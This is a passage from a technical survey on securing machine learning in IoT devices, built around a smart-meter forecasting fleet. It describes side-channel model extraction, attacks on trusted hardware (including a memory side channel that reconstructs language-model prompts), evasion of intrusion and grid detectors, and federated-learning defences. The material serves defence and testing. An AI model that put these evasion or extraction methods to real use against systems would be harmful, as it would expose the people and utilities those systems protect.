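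Such leaks matter most for cameras, voice assistants and medical devices. They matter less for electricity meters, because an attacker close enough to place a probe could measure the home's current directly.

### Why full copies remain difficult

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements and counted how many it would take to build a copy as accurate as the original. For comparison, they included AES, a standard encryption method, where the attacker needs the exact key:

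| Target | Layers | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Encryption scrambles its data, so even similar inputs produce very different signals. A classifier instead produces similar signals for similar inputs, and its deeper layers receive less varied data, which gives the attacker less to compare. Rounding can also hide differences from the attacker. In a common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives exactly 8, and no measurement of that total can show which was added.

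Realistic noise made the attack much harder. With noise matched to the *BarraCUDA* experiments and 12.24 million measurements, the researchers recovered 34% of the first layer's weights in a trained classifier and under 2% of the second layer's. They could reproduce the earlier results of 86% and 76% only when they used random weights and supplied the correct preceding values at every step.

These findings are less reassuring for the meter because its forecaster has just three layers, and the attack's difficulty grew steeply with the number of layers but hardly at all with the number of weights. The meter's simple processor would also do one multiplication at a time, which gives a cleaner signal than a graphics chip does. The simulations covered only floating-point arithmetic, whereas many small devices use whole numbers to save memory.

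### Masking, shuffling and alternating weights

Masking is secret sharing inside a single chip. The chip splits each weight into two random shares and multiplies each share by the input separately. If it chooses new shares each time, the signal from either share alone is random. This at least doubles the multiplications, and ReLU needs extra steps because neither share alone shows whether the total is negative. Kurian and colleagues note that masking offers formal guarantees but generally requires changes to the hardware of specialised chips. An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but this takes many more measurements.

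Shuffling means calculating a layer's outputs in random order. With 64 outputs, a measurement taken at a given moment captures the output under attack in only about one of every 64 runs. Shuffling suits a meter's sequential processor but not chips that calculate many outputs at once.

For the Edge TPU, Kurian and colleagues train several versions of each layer that work equally well in any combination, and the device randomly picks one version of each layer for every run. Three versions of each of three layers give 27 combinations. Storing these versions for the meter forecaster would take 125 kB instead of 42 kB. In their tests, accuracy changed by less than one percent, and resistance to measurement grew faster than memory use and running time. However, the Edge TPU must compute every version of a convolutional layer and discard all but one result.

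The team judged success with a standard leakage test, which compares measurements for one fixed input with measurements for random inputs:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average signal in each set, s its standard deviation and n the number of measurements. A t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. In its strongest setting, the defence kept t between these limits for most of the network. But the result also depends on the number of measurements. If the averages differ by 0.2 and both standard deviations are 2, then t is 2.2 with 1,000 measurements per set and 7.1 with 10,000. A manufacturer should therefore test with at least as many measurements as a thief could collect in a few weeks.

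### Protecting storage, layers and individual devices

Most thieves would try to read the model from storage before buying a probe. Encryption helps only if the key stays inside the processor, and the Flock camera's key was in its storage. With secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the signature on the next one before running it, beginning with code that nobody can alter. This prevents a thief from installing a program that prints out the weights, but the thief can still take measurements while the approved program runs.

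Some small processors have a trusted execution environment of their own, such as Arm's TrustZone. It keeps a compromised app away from the model but does not hide the chip's power draw. Because protected memory is scarce, a designer may want to put only the most sensitive layers there. This can fail in two ways:

- If only the meter network's last layer is protected, the device's owner can see the 64 values that enter it and the 48 forecasts that leave it. As with any linear layer, 65 suitable runs are enough to calculate every weight.
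- If only the first layers are protected, their outputs pass through open memory, where they may reveal the input just as the features in split inference do.

Partial protection makes more sense when the exposed layers come from a public model and contain nothing secret. The meter forecaster is small enough that its designer should first try to protect all of it.

Giving each device its own model stops one theft from exposing the whole fleet. But a personalised model reveals more about its home, as the experiment with Irish households showed. The models may also be similar enough that an evasion attack on one works on others, so a designer would have to test for this.

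### How a server isolates data and proves what it runs

On current servers, a trusted execution environment usually protects an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others. A program named the hypervisor manages these machines for the cloud company. AMD's version of the technology is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. In AMD's design, as *SNPGuard* (2024) describes it, isolation works like this:

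1. A security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each protected machine.
2. The chip encrypts the machine's data before writing it to memory.
3. A table records which memory belongs to which machine and stops the hypervisor from writing there.

The hypervisor still decides when the protected machine runs and which memory it gets.

Isolation is of little use if a meter sends its data to the wrong program. In *Federated Analytics in Practice*, Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024) describe how Meta's client devices use attestation to check:

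1. The operator publishes the program's code and a short fingerprint of it.
2. The chip signs a statement that contains the running program's fingerprint, its settings and a value for agreeing on a secret key.
3. The device verifies the signature, compares the fingerprint with the published one and checks that the settings are acceptable. If anything is wrong, it stops.
4. The device and the program agree on a key, and the device sends its data encrypted with it.

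An attack on attestation can be far worse than an attack on isolation, which exposes the data that one server processes. An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can sign a valid attestation for a program that no chip is protecting, and every meter that accepts it will send its data to that program.

### Watching a protected program from outside

A hypervisor can see which parts of memory a protected program uses, even though it cannot read their contents. Suppose a program counts fault codes from industrial pumps in a table with four bytes per code. The hypervisor can see which 4,096-byte page the program accesses, which narrows a report down to 1,024 codes. It can narrow the report down to 16 codes by watching the processor's cache, which works in blocks of 64 bytes. Adding noise to the published totals does not hide these accesses.

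Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit, *SNPeek*, to measure such leaks on AMD servers. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access, and the researchers score an attack by how much it improves on guessing. They found a leak in an open-source program that finds the most common items among many users, a type of program Google has deployed. An operator can make the leak worse by dropping honest reports and adding crafted ones. In another system that runs queries written by outsiders, a malicious query could pass data to the hypervisor at 497 kilobits per second. At that rate, a year of one home's half-hourly readings could be sent in just over a second.

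Intel's TDX blocks some of the methods that work on AMD chips, but Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues described others in *TDXRay*. They targeted language models, which begin by looking up each piece of a prompt in a table. After about six hours of preparation, a malicious host could reconstruct prompts from a single run, recovering 287 of 500 test questions perfectly with one model and 316 with another.

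A program can prevent this by accessing memory in a pattern that does not depend on the data. This made each lookup in the table of word pieces 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds. The meter forecaster is easier to protect because it performs the same multiplications in the same order whatever the readings are, as long as its software does not skip zeros.

AMD's chips also leak information because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The hypervisor can read this text, so it can detect when a value changes and when it changes back. Zhang and colleagues found that this leak exposed even a lookup method designed to hide its access pattern.

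### Attacks on the memory wires and the signing keys

An attacker with physical access to a server can place a small circuit, an interposer, between the processor and a memory module and record the traffic. Three such attacks appeared in 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5. The parts for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker builds a dictionary of encrypted values, which works best for data with few possible values. A flag for whether a car is charging, for example, would have only two encrypted forms at a given address. TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

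Attackers may also be able to obtain signing keys without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the seed behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD server chips. A meter would accept a signature made with a key derived from that seed as valid.

Isolation also depends on complicated software inside the trusted part. Version 1.5 of TDX added almost 35,000 lines of code, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). CRN's *Intel*, a trade-press article, reports that Google's researchers helped Intel find and fix five flaws, the worst of which would have let a server's operator defeat the protection completely. Such fixes protect users only if the operator installs them and the devices reject older versions.

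### What the chip makers promise

AMD answered the two studies of memory access in short notices, AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) and AMD's *TDXRay* (2026). It classed the techniques as known and outside its threat model, and advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Its Zen 5 processors can hide the encrypted text from the hypervisor and restrict access to performance counters, which closes two of the paths these attacks use. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) maintains that software inside the protected machine can prevent the attack if developers follow Intel's guidance. Zhang and colleagues consider the strictest form of this advice impractical for general software, so developers must find the leaks in their own programs.

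Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks with an interposer from their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix. Buyers may not expect this exclusion. *SNPGuard*, for instance, describes AMD's technology as protecting against an attacker with physical access.

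The exclusion matters a great deal if the utility keeps the server in its own building. The utility could then carry out the excluded attack on the hardware that is meant to protect the meters' data from the utility. An independent data centre would be safer. Intel advises users to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and some of its newer processors let the owner prove during attestation which machines it controls. Meters could then accept only machines in approved locations, which would also make a signing key stolen from some other server useless.

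Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) combines hardware isolation with guarded data centres. Relays run by other companies hide users' network addresses, so an attacker who has compromised one server cannot easily direct a particular user's request to it. The guards keep outsiders away from the hardware, but users still have to trust Google because it controls the data centres.

### Adding cryptography to the hardware

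Gascón and Raykova cite both *SNPeek* and *TDXRay* as reasons not to rely on hardware alone. In Google's combined system, individual reports stay encrypted even inside the protected memory. The meter fleet could apply the same principle by having each meter mask its update before sending it to the trusted server. A broken chip would then expose the sum of the updates but no single home's update. The meters would have to create the masks themselves, because a broken chip would also expose any masks the server created.

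This second layer is practical because adding up updates takes little computation. A doorbell camera that needs a large cloud model to interpret a picture has no equally light option, since the model has to process the picture itself. Its owner must either trust the hardware and the people who guard it or accept the limits of a smaller model on the camera.

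## Testing detectors against inputs crafted to evade them

An evasion attack alters only the input to a trained model, so, unlike a backdoor attack, it doesn't require access to training. Most research on evasion in IoT is about intrusion detectors, programs that check network traffic for signs of an attack, such as a hijacked camera scanning the other devices in a home.

### A one-step attack on a small detector

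The attacker starts with an input x whose correct label is y and looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a budget ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L its loss and ‖δ‖ the size of the change. Often the size means the largest change to any single feature. The fast gradient sign method then takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L is taken with respect to the input, not the weights, and its sign is +1 or −1 for each feature. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and brings the input back into the permitted range after each one.

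Suppose a detector describes a flow, a series of packets between two devices, by three numbers: packets per second p (in hundreds), average packet size q (in hundreds of bytes) and volume per second v (in tens of thousands of bytes). It raises an alarm if

score = p + 0.5q − 0.4v − 0.6

is above 0. An attack flow with p = 2, q = 3 and v = 6 scores 0.5. Lowering this score raises the loss, so the attacker reduces p and q and increases v. With ε = 0.3, the new input is (1.7, 2.7, 6.3), which scores −0.07 and raises no alarm. For a linear detector, no other change within the budget lowers the score further.

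But volume is the number of packets times their size, and 1.7 × 2.7 is 4.59, not 6.3, so no real flow has these three values. With the correct volume, the altered flow scores 0.61, higher than the original. The best valid change within the same budget lowers the score only to 0.44, so the detector still raises an alarm.

### Changes that cannot happen in practice

Network features, unlike the pixels in an image, cannot all be changed independently. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts these features into three groups. An outside attacker can set a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. These determine the totals and rates, while the replies, protocol and ports stay fixed. The altered traffic must also still do its job, since a flood with too few packets will not overwhelm its target. Sensor readings must be physically possible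 and consistent with other sensors.

Many tests do not apply these limits. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD, an older collection of general network traffic. With the worst attack, 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, for example because they paired a protocol with a service that does not use it. Discarding invalid records reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%.

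That drop may overstate the detector's safety, because the attacks were not designed to produce valid records. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) let the attacker change only 42 of 82 features of office-type network traffic. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows still broke arithmetic links between features. But the attacks remained about as strong when Zaro recalculated the linked features after every step. In the hardest test, a convolutional network detected 20.7% of attack flows with the recalculation and 18.7% without it. A tester should therefore rerun the attack with the constraints built in rather than just filter its results.

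Even a valid-looking record may change when it is converted into packets. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) altered the gaps between packets from cameras, speakers and other IoT devices. When they saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back, its anomaly scores returned almost to their original level. Saving had rounded the gaps to whole microseconds and forced the timestamps to move forward.

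Tests that ignore physical constraints can also hide a risk. In power grids, a plain gradient attack on a detector of false readings rarely succeeds and makes the readings less consistent with physics, according to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026). But *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that takes the physics into account. On average, it evaded the most resistant detector in each run 72.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard gradient attack.

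*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defends tests without constraints on the grounds that every real attack eventually changes the features. This argument holds when no change to the features can fool a detector, because no real traffic within the same limits can fool it either. But if a change does fool the detector, the tester still has to show that an attacker could produce it. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, therefore treat their unconstrained results on IoT botnet traffic as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof of a workable attack.

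### Attacks on IoT traffic that respect the constraints

Debicha and colleagues assume an outside attacker who never queries the target detector. The attacker builds a similar network, trains a substitute detector on its traffic, and moves each attack flow step by step towards the average harmless flow until the substitute misses it. The attacker directly changes only the three controllable features. The researchers then tested the altered flows on the target detector.

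XGBoost, a detector made of many decision trees, caught all the distributed flooding attacks in one IoT dataset and 96% in another. When the attacks were altered to evade detection, these rates fell to 14% and 38%. The alterations mostly changed the duration by an average of about a second or less. However, the attacker had an advantage because its substitute model and the target detector learned from two halves of the same dataset. Data collected from a replica of someone else's factory would match the target's data less closely.

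Zaro's similar tree models, by contrast, still caught over 99% of attack flows when the attacker had a budget of 0.2, which at most roughly doubles a typical feature. One likely reason is that Debicha and colleagues' detectors used only 13 features, eight of which the attacker could change directly or indirectly. Zaro's had 40 features that the attacker could not change, such as those based on the victim's replies. He suggests, but did not test, that the trees relied on these. Including such features is an easy precaution.

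Changing only the timing of packets can be enough to evade a detector. Many detectors divide traffic into windows of, say, two seconds and calculate statistics for each. A packet due at 1.9 seconds counts towards the next window if it is delayed by 0.2 seconds. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) tests an attack that shifts packets across these boundaries by no more than each flow's normal variation in timing. The attacker must control when a device sends packets but does not need to know anything about the detector or query it.

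On a 40-device industrial testbed, this hid 85% to 96% of the previously detected windows of one slow flooding attack. On the other dataset, it hid under 2% of windows for flooding, scanning and password attacks. Some windows went undetected because the attack had emptied them of packets, leaving no record for the detector to classify. A detector that also counts missing windows, or uses overlapping ones, might recover some of the lost detections.

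### Wi-Fi sensing, power grids and load forecasts

Wi-Fi signals change as people move, so a model can use them to recognise activities such as walking or falling. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, attacked five such models, with and without limits on how a real radio signal can vary across frequencies, time and antennas. The table gives the share of successful attacks, averaged over models and budgets:

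| Data and attacker | No physical limits | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, exact model | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Homes and offices, exact model | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Laboratory, different model | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Homes and offices, different model | 14.4% | 5.0% |

The researchers changed the digital data without transmitting anything, so even the lower figures may be too high for an attack by radio. Models that identify people by their Wi-Fi traces appeared much harder to fool, but the comparison is uneven because the attacker had to make those models name a particular wrong person, while any wrong activity counted as a success.

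Grid operators check that meter readings are physically consistent. Suppose a cable carries 10 kW to two buildings whose meters read 6 and 4 kW. Changing the 6 to a 3 leaves a gap of 3 kW, but an attacker who also changes the 10 to a 7 leaves none. In general, operators model the readings as z = Hx plus noise, where x is the state of the grid and H describes its wiring. They find the state x̂ that fits best and raise an alarm if the gap ‖z − Hx̂‖ is too large. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings shifts the estimated state by c and leaves the gap unchanged.

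A learned detector can catch some of these consistent attacks because the resulting states are unusual. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on a simulated grid that reached an F1 of 0.97, averaged over normal and attacked readings. Its F1 fell to 0.33 when an attacker who knew H and could see the detector's scores searched for the c that looked most normal.

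Attackers can also target forecasts. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) considers an attacker who alters forecasts so that a factory buys electricity when it is expensive. In the meter fleet, a few compromised homes have a limited effect on the total forecast. If an average home uses 0.15 kWh per half hour, 5,000 homes use 750 kWh. To raise the total forecast by 10%, 50 compromised meters would each have to add 1.5 kWh, as much as a 3 kW heater running continuously. Capping each home's forecast would limit the effect further. An attacker who controls the meter's software can also report any forecast directly, so evasion matters mainly when the attacker can alter only the readings.

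### How privacy measures change the risk

Federated learning gives every participant the exact model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) therefore treats participants as the source of evasion attacks. Zaro's experiments did not involve federated learning, but they show what the exact model is worth. The table gives the share of attack flows that two neural networks still detected at a budget of 0.5, which changes a typical feature about fivefold:

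| Attacker has | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute model | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| The exact model, using gradients | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Answers to queries, with scores | 18.7% | 66.7% |

The query attack was the most effective, but an outsider would have to send the detector up to 168 queries per flow. A participant can run the same queries on their own copy of the detector without anyone noticing.

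Federated averaging may also lead designers to choose less robust models. The tree models withstood Zaro's attacks much better than the neural networks, but trees have no common set of weights to average, so training them across devices requires other methods.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite a study in which personalised models trained on adversarial inputs were 60% more robust to attacks by fellow participants than standard ones. An input crafted on one device's model is less likely to fool a different model. This approach needs more computing, and personalised models carry an extra privacy risk.

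Adversarial training, which also trains a model on inputs crafted to evade it, can weaken privacy. In 2019, Song and colleagues tested six defences against evasion, and all six made membership inference easier. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that such training can increase the influence of individual records. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, reports that certified defences also leak more as robustness increases.

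Newer work extends the finding to model inversion, which reconstructs typical or actual training data from a finished model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that simple changes to the attack raised leakage of face images by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. With these stronger attacks, the more robust models also leaked more. A possible reason comes from *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which found that several privacy defences worked by making models rely on fragile, easily attacked features. The evidence comes from images, so it gives a reason to repeat the privacy tests on a hardened meter model but does not predict the result.

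The effect of differentially private training on robustness is disputed. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* reports that clipping and noise tend to make models easier to fool, because training converges more slowly and the boundaries between classes are less smooth. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. However, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites a 2023 analysis by Zhang and Bu in which private models were also robust. These results suggest that a loss of robustness is a risk but not inevitable. A utility can measure any loss by training its model with and without noise and giving the attacker the same budget against both.

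Adversarial training is harder to combine with differentially private training when the privacy guarantee covers individual examples, because each attacked copy of an example also uses the original data. The combination is simpler for the meter fleet because each meter clips its whole update, so attacked copies made on the meter add computing time but no privacy loss.

Ennaji and colleagues observe that operators increasingly limit, log and monitor queries. Encryption hides suspicious patterns in those queries, as it does when someone tries to copy a model, and local processing hides the queries altogether. Losing this monitoring matters for query attacks, though not for the substitute-model and timing attacks, which send no queries. However, *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) points out that many studies overstate the danger from query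 attacks by assuming an unlimited number of queries.

### What the defences achieve and cost

The table compares four defences. They faced different attacks, so the results do not rank them.

| Defence | Result under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on physically valid attacks (Hoque and colleagues) | Share of false grid readings caught rose from 26% to 53% | F1 without an attack fell from 0.89 to 0.84 |
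| Ensemble of 13 detectors (Debicha and colleagues) | Average detection rose from 49–64% to 60–74% | 2.3 times the delay |
| Randomised smoothing (Hoque and colleagues) | F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.80 | False alarms in 9.1% of normal windows |
| Exact check of tree models (Zaro) | At least 99.8% of flows certified at a budget of 0.2 | A long search, done once before deployment |

Adversarial training adds no computation when the model is used, but it slows training because the device must first search for a damaging input. With ten gradient steps per example, a meter would do about 11 times the usual computation. The attacks used in training also need to match those the model will face. Even after training on valid attacks, the grid detector missed nearly half.

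The ensemble trains one small detector per feature to recognise altered traffic and combines their votes. In one pairing of models, it lowered detection from 50% to 39%. The published comparison gives no false-alarm rate for the added filter, so part of the gain could come from flagging more of all kinds of traffic. The attacker also did not know about the filter. Bunzel and Siwakoti's two detectors have the same limitation. They caught about 99% of altered traffic, but both examine only the packet gaps that the attack was known to change.

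Randomised smoothing runs a model many times on an input, adding different random noise each time, and takes a majority vote of the answers. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the result. For the meter forecaster, 100 runs would take about a million multiplications, which is feasible, but a camera model would become far too slow. The false alarms are a bigger problem, because with half-second windows, a rate of 9.1% means one about every five and a half seconds.

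For tree models, Zaro used an exact search to prove that no permitted change could avoid an alarm. A model with 300 trees of depth 8 needs at most 2,400 comparisons per flow, but it could occupy about 1.2 MB of memory at eight bytes per node. Such a model suits a home gateway better than a sensor with only a few kilobytes.

A certificate also covers only variations of known attacks. The models had all scored above 90% for robustness, but when Zaro left one whole type of attack out of training, the two tree models detected on average 76% and 40% of it, and the neural networks detected about a quarter.

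Cross-checks work when the sensors measure different things. On real traffic from grid control equipment, Hoque and colleagues' network-based detector caught 87% to 98% of attacks that blocked or replayed messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that altered values. In simulation, the physical check caught 99% of crude false values but only about 6% of fully consistent ones, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Attackers who knew part of the wiring were the easiest to catch because their changes were large but inconsistent.

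This check can preserve privacy because secure aggregation already gives a utility the total for 100 homes, which it can compare with the reading from a meter on the cable that supplies them. The sum takes almost no computation on the meters. But if the homes use 15 kWh in half an hour and line losses leave an uncertainty of 2%, a reading falsified by less than 0.3 kWh would go unnoticed.

### A test with an attacker who knows the defence

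Tekeste and colleagues recommend attacks adapted to the defence, equal budgets for all models and a stated limit on queries. For an IoT detector, the test could run as follows:

1. List which inputs the attacker can set, which follow from others and which stay fixed. Build these rules into the attack. Replay the altered packets on a test network, or reproduce the altered signal at the sensor, and confirm that the attack still does its harm.
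2. Set the alarm threshold on normal data from a later period than the training data. Include normal data in the attack test too, since *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) notes that false alarms are otherwise impossible to measure. If 5,000 meters each run one check every half hour, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 2,400 alarms a day.
3. Try attackers with only control of timing, with a substitute model, with a fixed number of queries and with the exact model. In a federated system, the last of these is an ordinary participant.
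4. Give the attacker the defence as well. If s is the detector's score and r the score of an added filter, the attacker should minimise s(x + δ) + λ · r(x + δ) for several values of λ. Against smoothing, the attacker should average gradients over many noisy copies. Against a physical check, they should use only consistent changes and introduce them slowly. On a simulated grid with 118 connection points, Hoque and colleagues' best test caught every attack that shifted a voltage angle by 0.05 degrees per step, but only 48% at 0.02 degrees.
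5. Raise the budget until the attack succeeds. If even enormous changes fail, or random changes work better than gradient steps, the attack is probably broken or the defence is merely hiding the gradients. A query attack can help to tell which.
6. Leave out each type of attack in turn during training and report how much of it the detector catches, separately from the evasion results.
7. Repeat the membership tests after any adversarial training, and the evasion tests after any change to the privacy noise.

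## Combining the defences for one fleet of devices

No single method protects the meter fleet from every attacker, and each reduces accuracy or uses extra bandwidth or computing power. Laidi and colleagues reviewed 190 studies for their survey of federated learning in IoT and concluded that no one solution suits every case. The utility should choose its defences in order, because an early choice can make a later one unnecessary or impossible.

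### Deciding whether the meters need to learn

A utility that buys electricity for the whole fleet needs only tomorrow's total demand, which it can forecast from past totals. If a meter at the substation measures those totals, the utility needs no data from the homes. Otherwise, each home's meter can submit its 48 half-hourly readings a day for secure summation. These take up 192 bytes, less than 0.5% of the size of a model update. *Prio* (2017) describes a system in which each device splits its report between servers and attaches a proof that the report is valid. An older phone needed just over 0.1 seconds to prepare 100 integers this way.

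The totals still need noise. Suppose each meter clips its vector of readings for the day to a norm of 2 kWh. At ε = 1 for a single day, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.8 kWh, or 1.3% of a half-hourly total of 750 kWh. Keeping ε at 1 for a household over a year of daily releases would take 19 times as much noise, about 25% of the same half-hourly total. A statistic released every day can therefore use up more privacy than a model trained once.

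Learning makes more sense if each home needs its own forecast, for instance to decide when to heat water or charge a car. Even then, a meter could train alone and send nothing. In *Federated Learning for Short-term Residential Load Forecasting* (2021), the best federated version, which grouped similar homes and then personalised the model, was about 5% more accurate than training in each home separately and took about a tenth of the computation. Privacy noise could easily cancel that gain in accuracy, since the strongest noise in Johansson and colleagues' electricity experiments raised the forecast error by 19%. The utility should run this comparison with the noise included before it builds anything else. The rest of the design assumes that shared training still performs better.

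### What leaves the meter and how the server adds it up

Each meter sends one update, clipped to a maximum length of C, in each round. Zaman and colleagues warn that the traffic patterns of encrypted updates can leak information, so every message should have the same size and be sent at a randomly assigned time. A new meter should collect several weeks of readings before it sends its first update, because an update based on only one or two days would reveal the most if another protection failed.

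The earlier example divided the fleet into groups of 100, which gave the utility 50 sums per round, each needing the full noise. The masks can instead link every meter to 99 others chosen at random from the whole fleet. They then cancel only in the total for all 5,000 homes, and each meter does the same amount of work as before. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) assume 40 such neighbours per device when they estimate the overhead of an earlier protocol.

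Masking itself takes little computation. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), five clients trained a model to forecast demand for electric-car charging. Each client had four neighbours and took 10.4 milliseconds to mask 46,860 weights on an ordinary processor. At the same rate, masking 10,416 weights with 99 neighbours would take about 57 milliseconds, or about 6 seconds on a meter 100 times slower. The clients exchanged 64 bytes per pair at the start and nothing extra in later rounds. This excludes the key shares that let a server recover when a device drops out, which would add about 20 kB per round at roughly 100 bytes per neighbour in each direction.

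Some meters reach the server only through other meters. In the network that Rahman and colleagues studied, each meter forwards its own model and those of the meters behind it, so the last of ten meters before the server would send 417 kB. With masking, it could add the ten masked updates and send 42 kB. But the server could no longer check each update separately, and one faulty relay could spoil the whole route's contributions.

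### Where to add the noise

For ε = 2 over 100 rounds, each entry of the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 25C. If the utility runs the server, each meter can add a share of this noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.35C. Increasing that figure by 5% would compensate for a tenth of the meters being absent.

In *Privacy-Preserving IoT in Connected Aircraft Cabin*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes to add noise on an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller. Each value took 0.18 milliseconds, so a whole update would take about 1.9 seconds. Their accuracy results are less useful because they probably added far too little noise. With noise added to each passenger's weight at ε = 0.3, they report an error of about 50 kg in the total weight of 500 passengers. Hiding individual weights that range from 50 to 120 kg at that ε would cause an error of several thousand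 kilograms.

Noise added by the meters still protects a home if the server sends a dead model to every meter but that home's, because the other meters add their shares of noise regardless. The protection fails if the server replaces the other meters with fake ones that add no noise. The home then has only its own share, which gives an ε of about 18 for a single round. An attested program that adds all the noise to the total avoids this problem, as long as the hardware is sound.

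### Checking updates and enrolling meters

A compromised meter can skip the clipping, so a strong design needs proof that each update is within the limit. *Armadillo* provides this and, unlike RoFL, can discard a bad update and still complete the sum. A round works as follows:

1. Each device encrypts its update with a fresh key of 256 numbers and proves that the update is within the limit and the encryption is correct.
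2. It splits the key into shares for a committee of 512 devices.
3. The server checks the proofs and removes the devices that fail.
4. The committee members add up their shares of the remaining keys, which lets the server decrypt the total and nothing else.

A device needed about 15 seconds on one core of an Apple M4 processor for an update of about 16,000 entries. The security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. Running the server program in a trusted execution environment would give the meters evidence that it does, and the same program could add the noise. Ma and colleagues also suggest that each device send the committee a fingerprint of the model it received, so the committee can exclude devices whose model differs from the majority's.

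A body independent of the utility should control enrolment and accept one key per installed meter. The meters should agree on their shared secrets at installation. *SAFE* (2021) tested secure aggregation on twelve home routers and had them exchange keys in advance, because it found RSA decryption and random number generation slow on such devices.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a list of keys shows who took part in each round. It suggests group signatures that hide the sender but expose anyone who submits twice. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) similarly limits each device to one anonymous contribution per collection. Anonymity is of little use in this fleet because every meter takes part in every round. Named keys are more useful because they let the utility find and inspect a meter whose proofs keep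 failing.

### What to release and monitor

The utility should release only the noisy model from each round and, after training, the total of the homes' forecasts. The forecasts depend on recent readings, so the meters should submit them through secure summation with noise, like the daily totals above.

Each new training run adds to the privacy loss. If the same homes take part in five yearly runs, each with ε = 2, the combined ε is about 4.7. The utility should track this total across all runs and stop training when it reaches a published limit.

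Monitoring cannot rely on individual updates, but several other signals remain:

- the gap between the total forecast and the substation's reading
- the number of missing meters and failed proofs
- a noisy count of the meters that had to clip their updates
- forecasts for inputs with unusual patterns, which might trigger a backdoor

The utility should also keep earlier versions of the model, so that it can go back to one if the forecasts suddenly get worse.

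### When a gateway has to do the work

An ESP32 has 520 kB of working memory and can train the forecaster, mask an update and add noise. Producing proofs is harder because the proof system in *Armadillo* uses about 1 MB of fixed public values for an update of this size, and the encrypted update alone takes up 333 kB. The computation would also take two hours if the microcontroller were 500 times slower than the M4 core.

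Homomorphic encryption is no easier. *Complex domain approach for reversible data hiding and homomorphic encryption* (2025) reports that one encryption took 6.14 seconds on an emulated ESP32, with a method about four times as demanding as the ordinary version. Even with the ordinary version, encrypting 10,416 weights one by one would take more than four hours.

A gateway is a more powerful device that connects the meter to the internet. In *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, Emmaka and Tran (2025) used a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer comparable to a gateway, to encrypt and mask 8,192 values in 0.43 seconds, with an upload of 787 kB. However, their protocol cannot yet handle dropouts, and the masking work grows with the number of participants, which was only 50 in this test.

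The gateway's location determines how much trust it needs. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes edge servers that combine nearby devices' updates and argues that they reduce the privacy concerns of a single central server. But a gateway that serves a street and creates the proofs has to see every home's update, because it cannot prove the size of an update that the meter has already masked. This makes it another honest-but-curious server. A hub in each home sees only that household's update, so the strong design needs 5,000 hubs. Each hub must also have secure software, because a hijacked one could replace the meter's update with any other within the limit.

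### A budget for each meter and round

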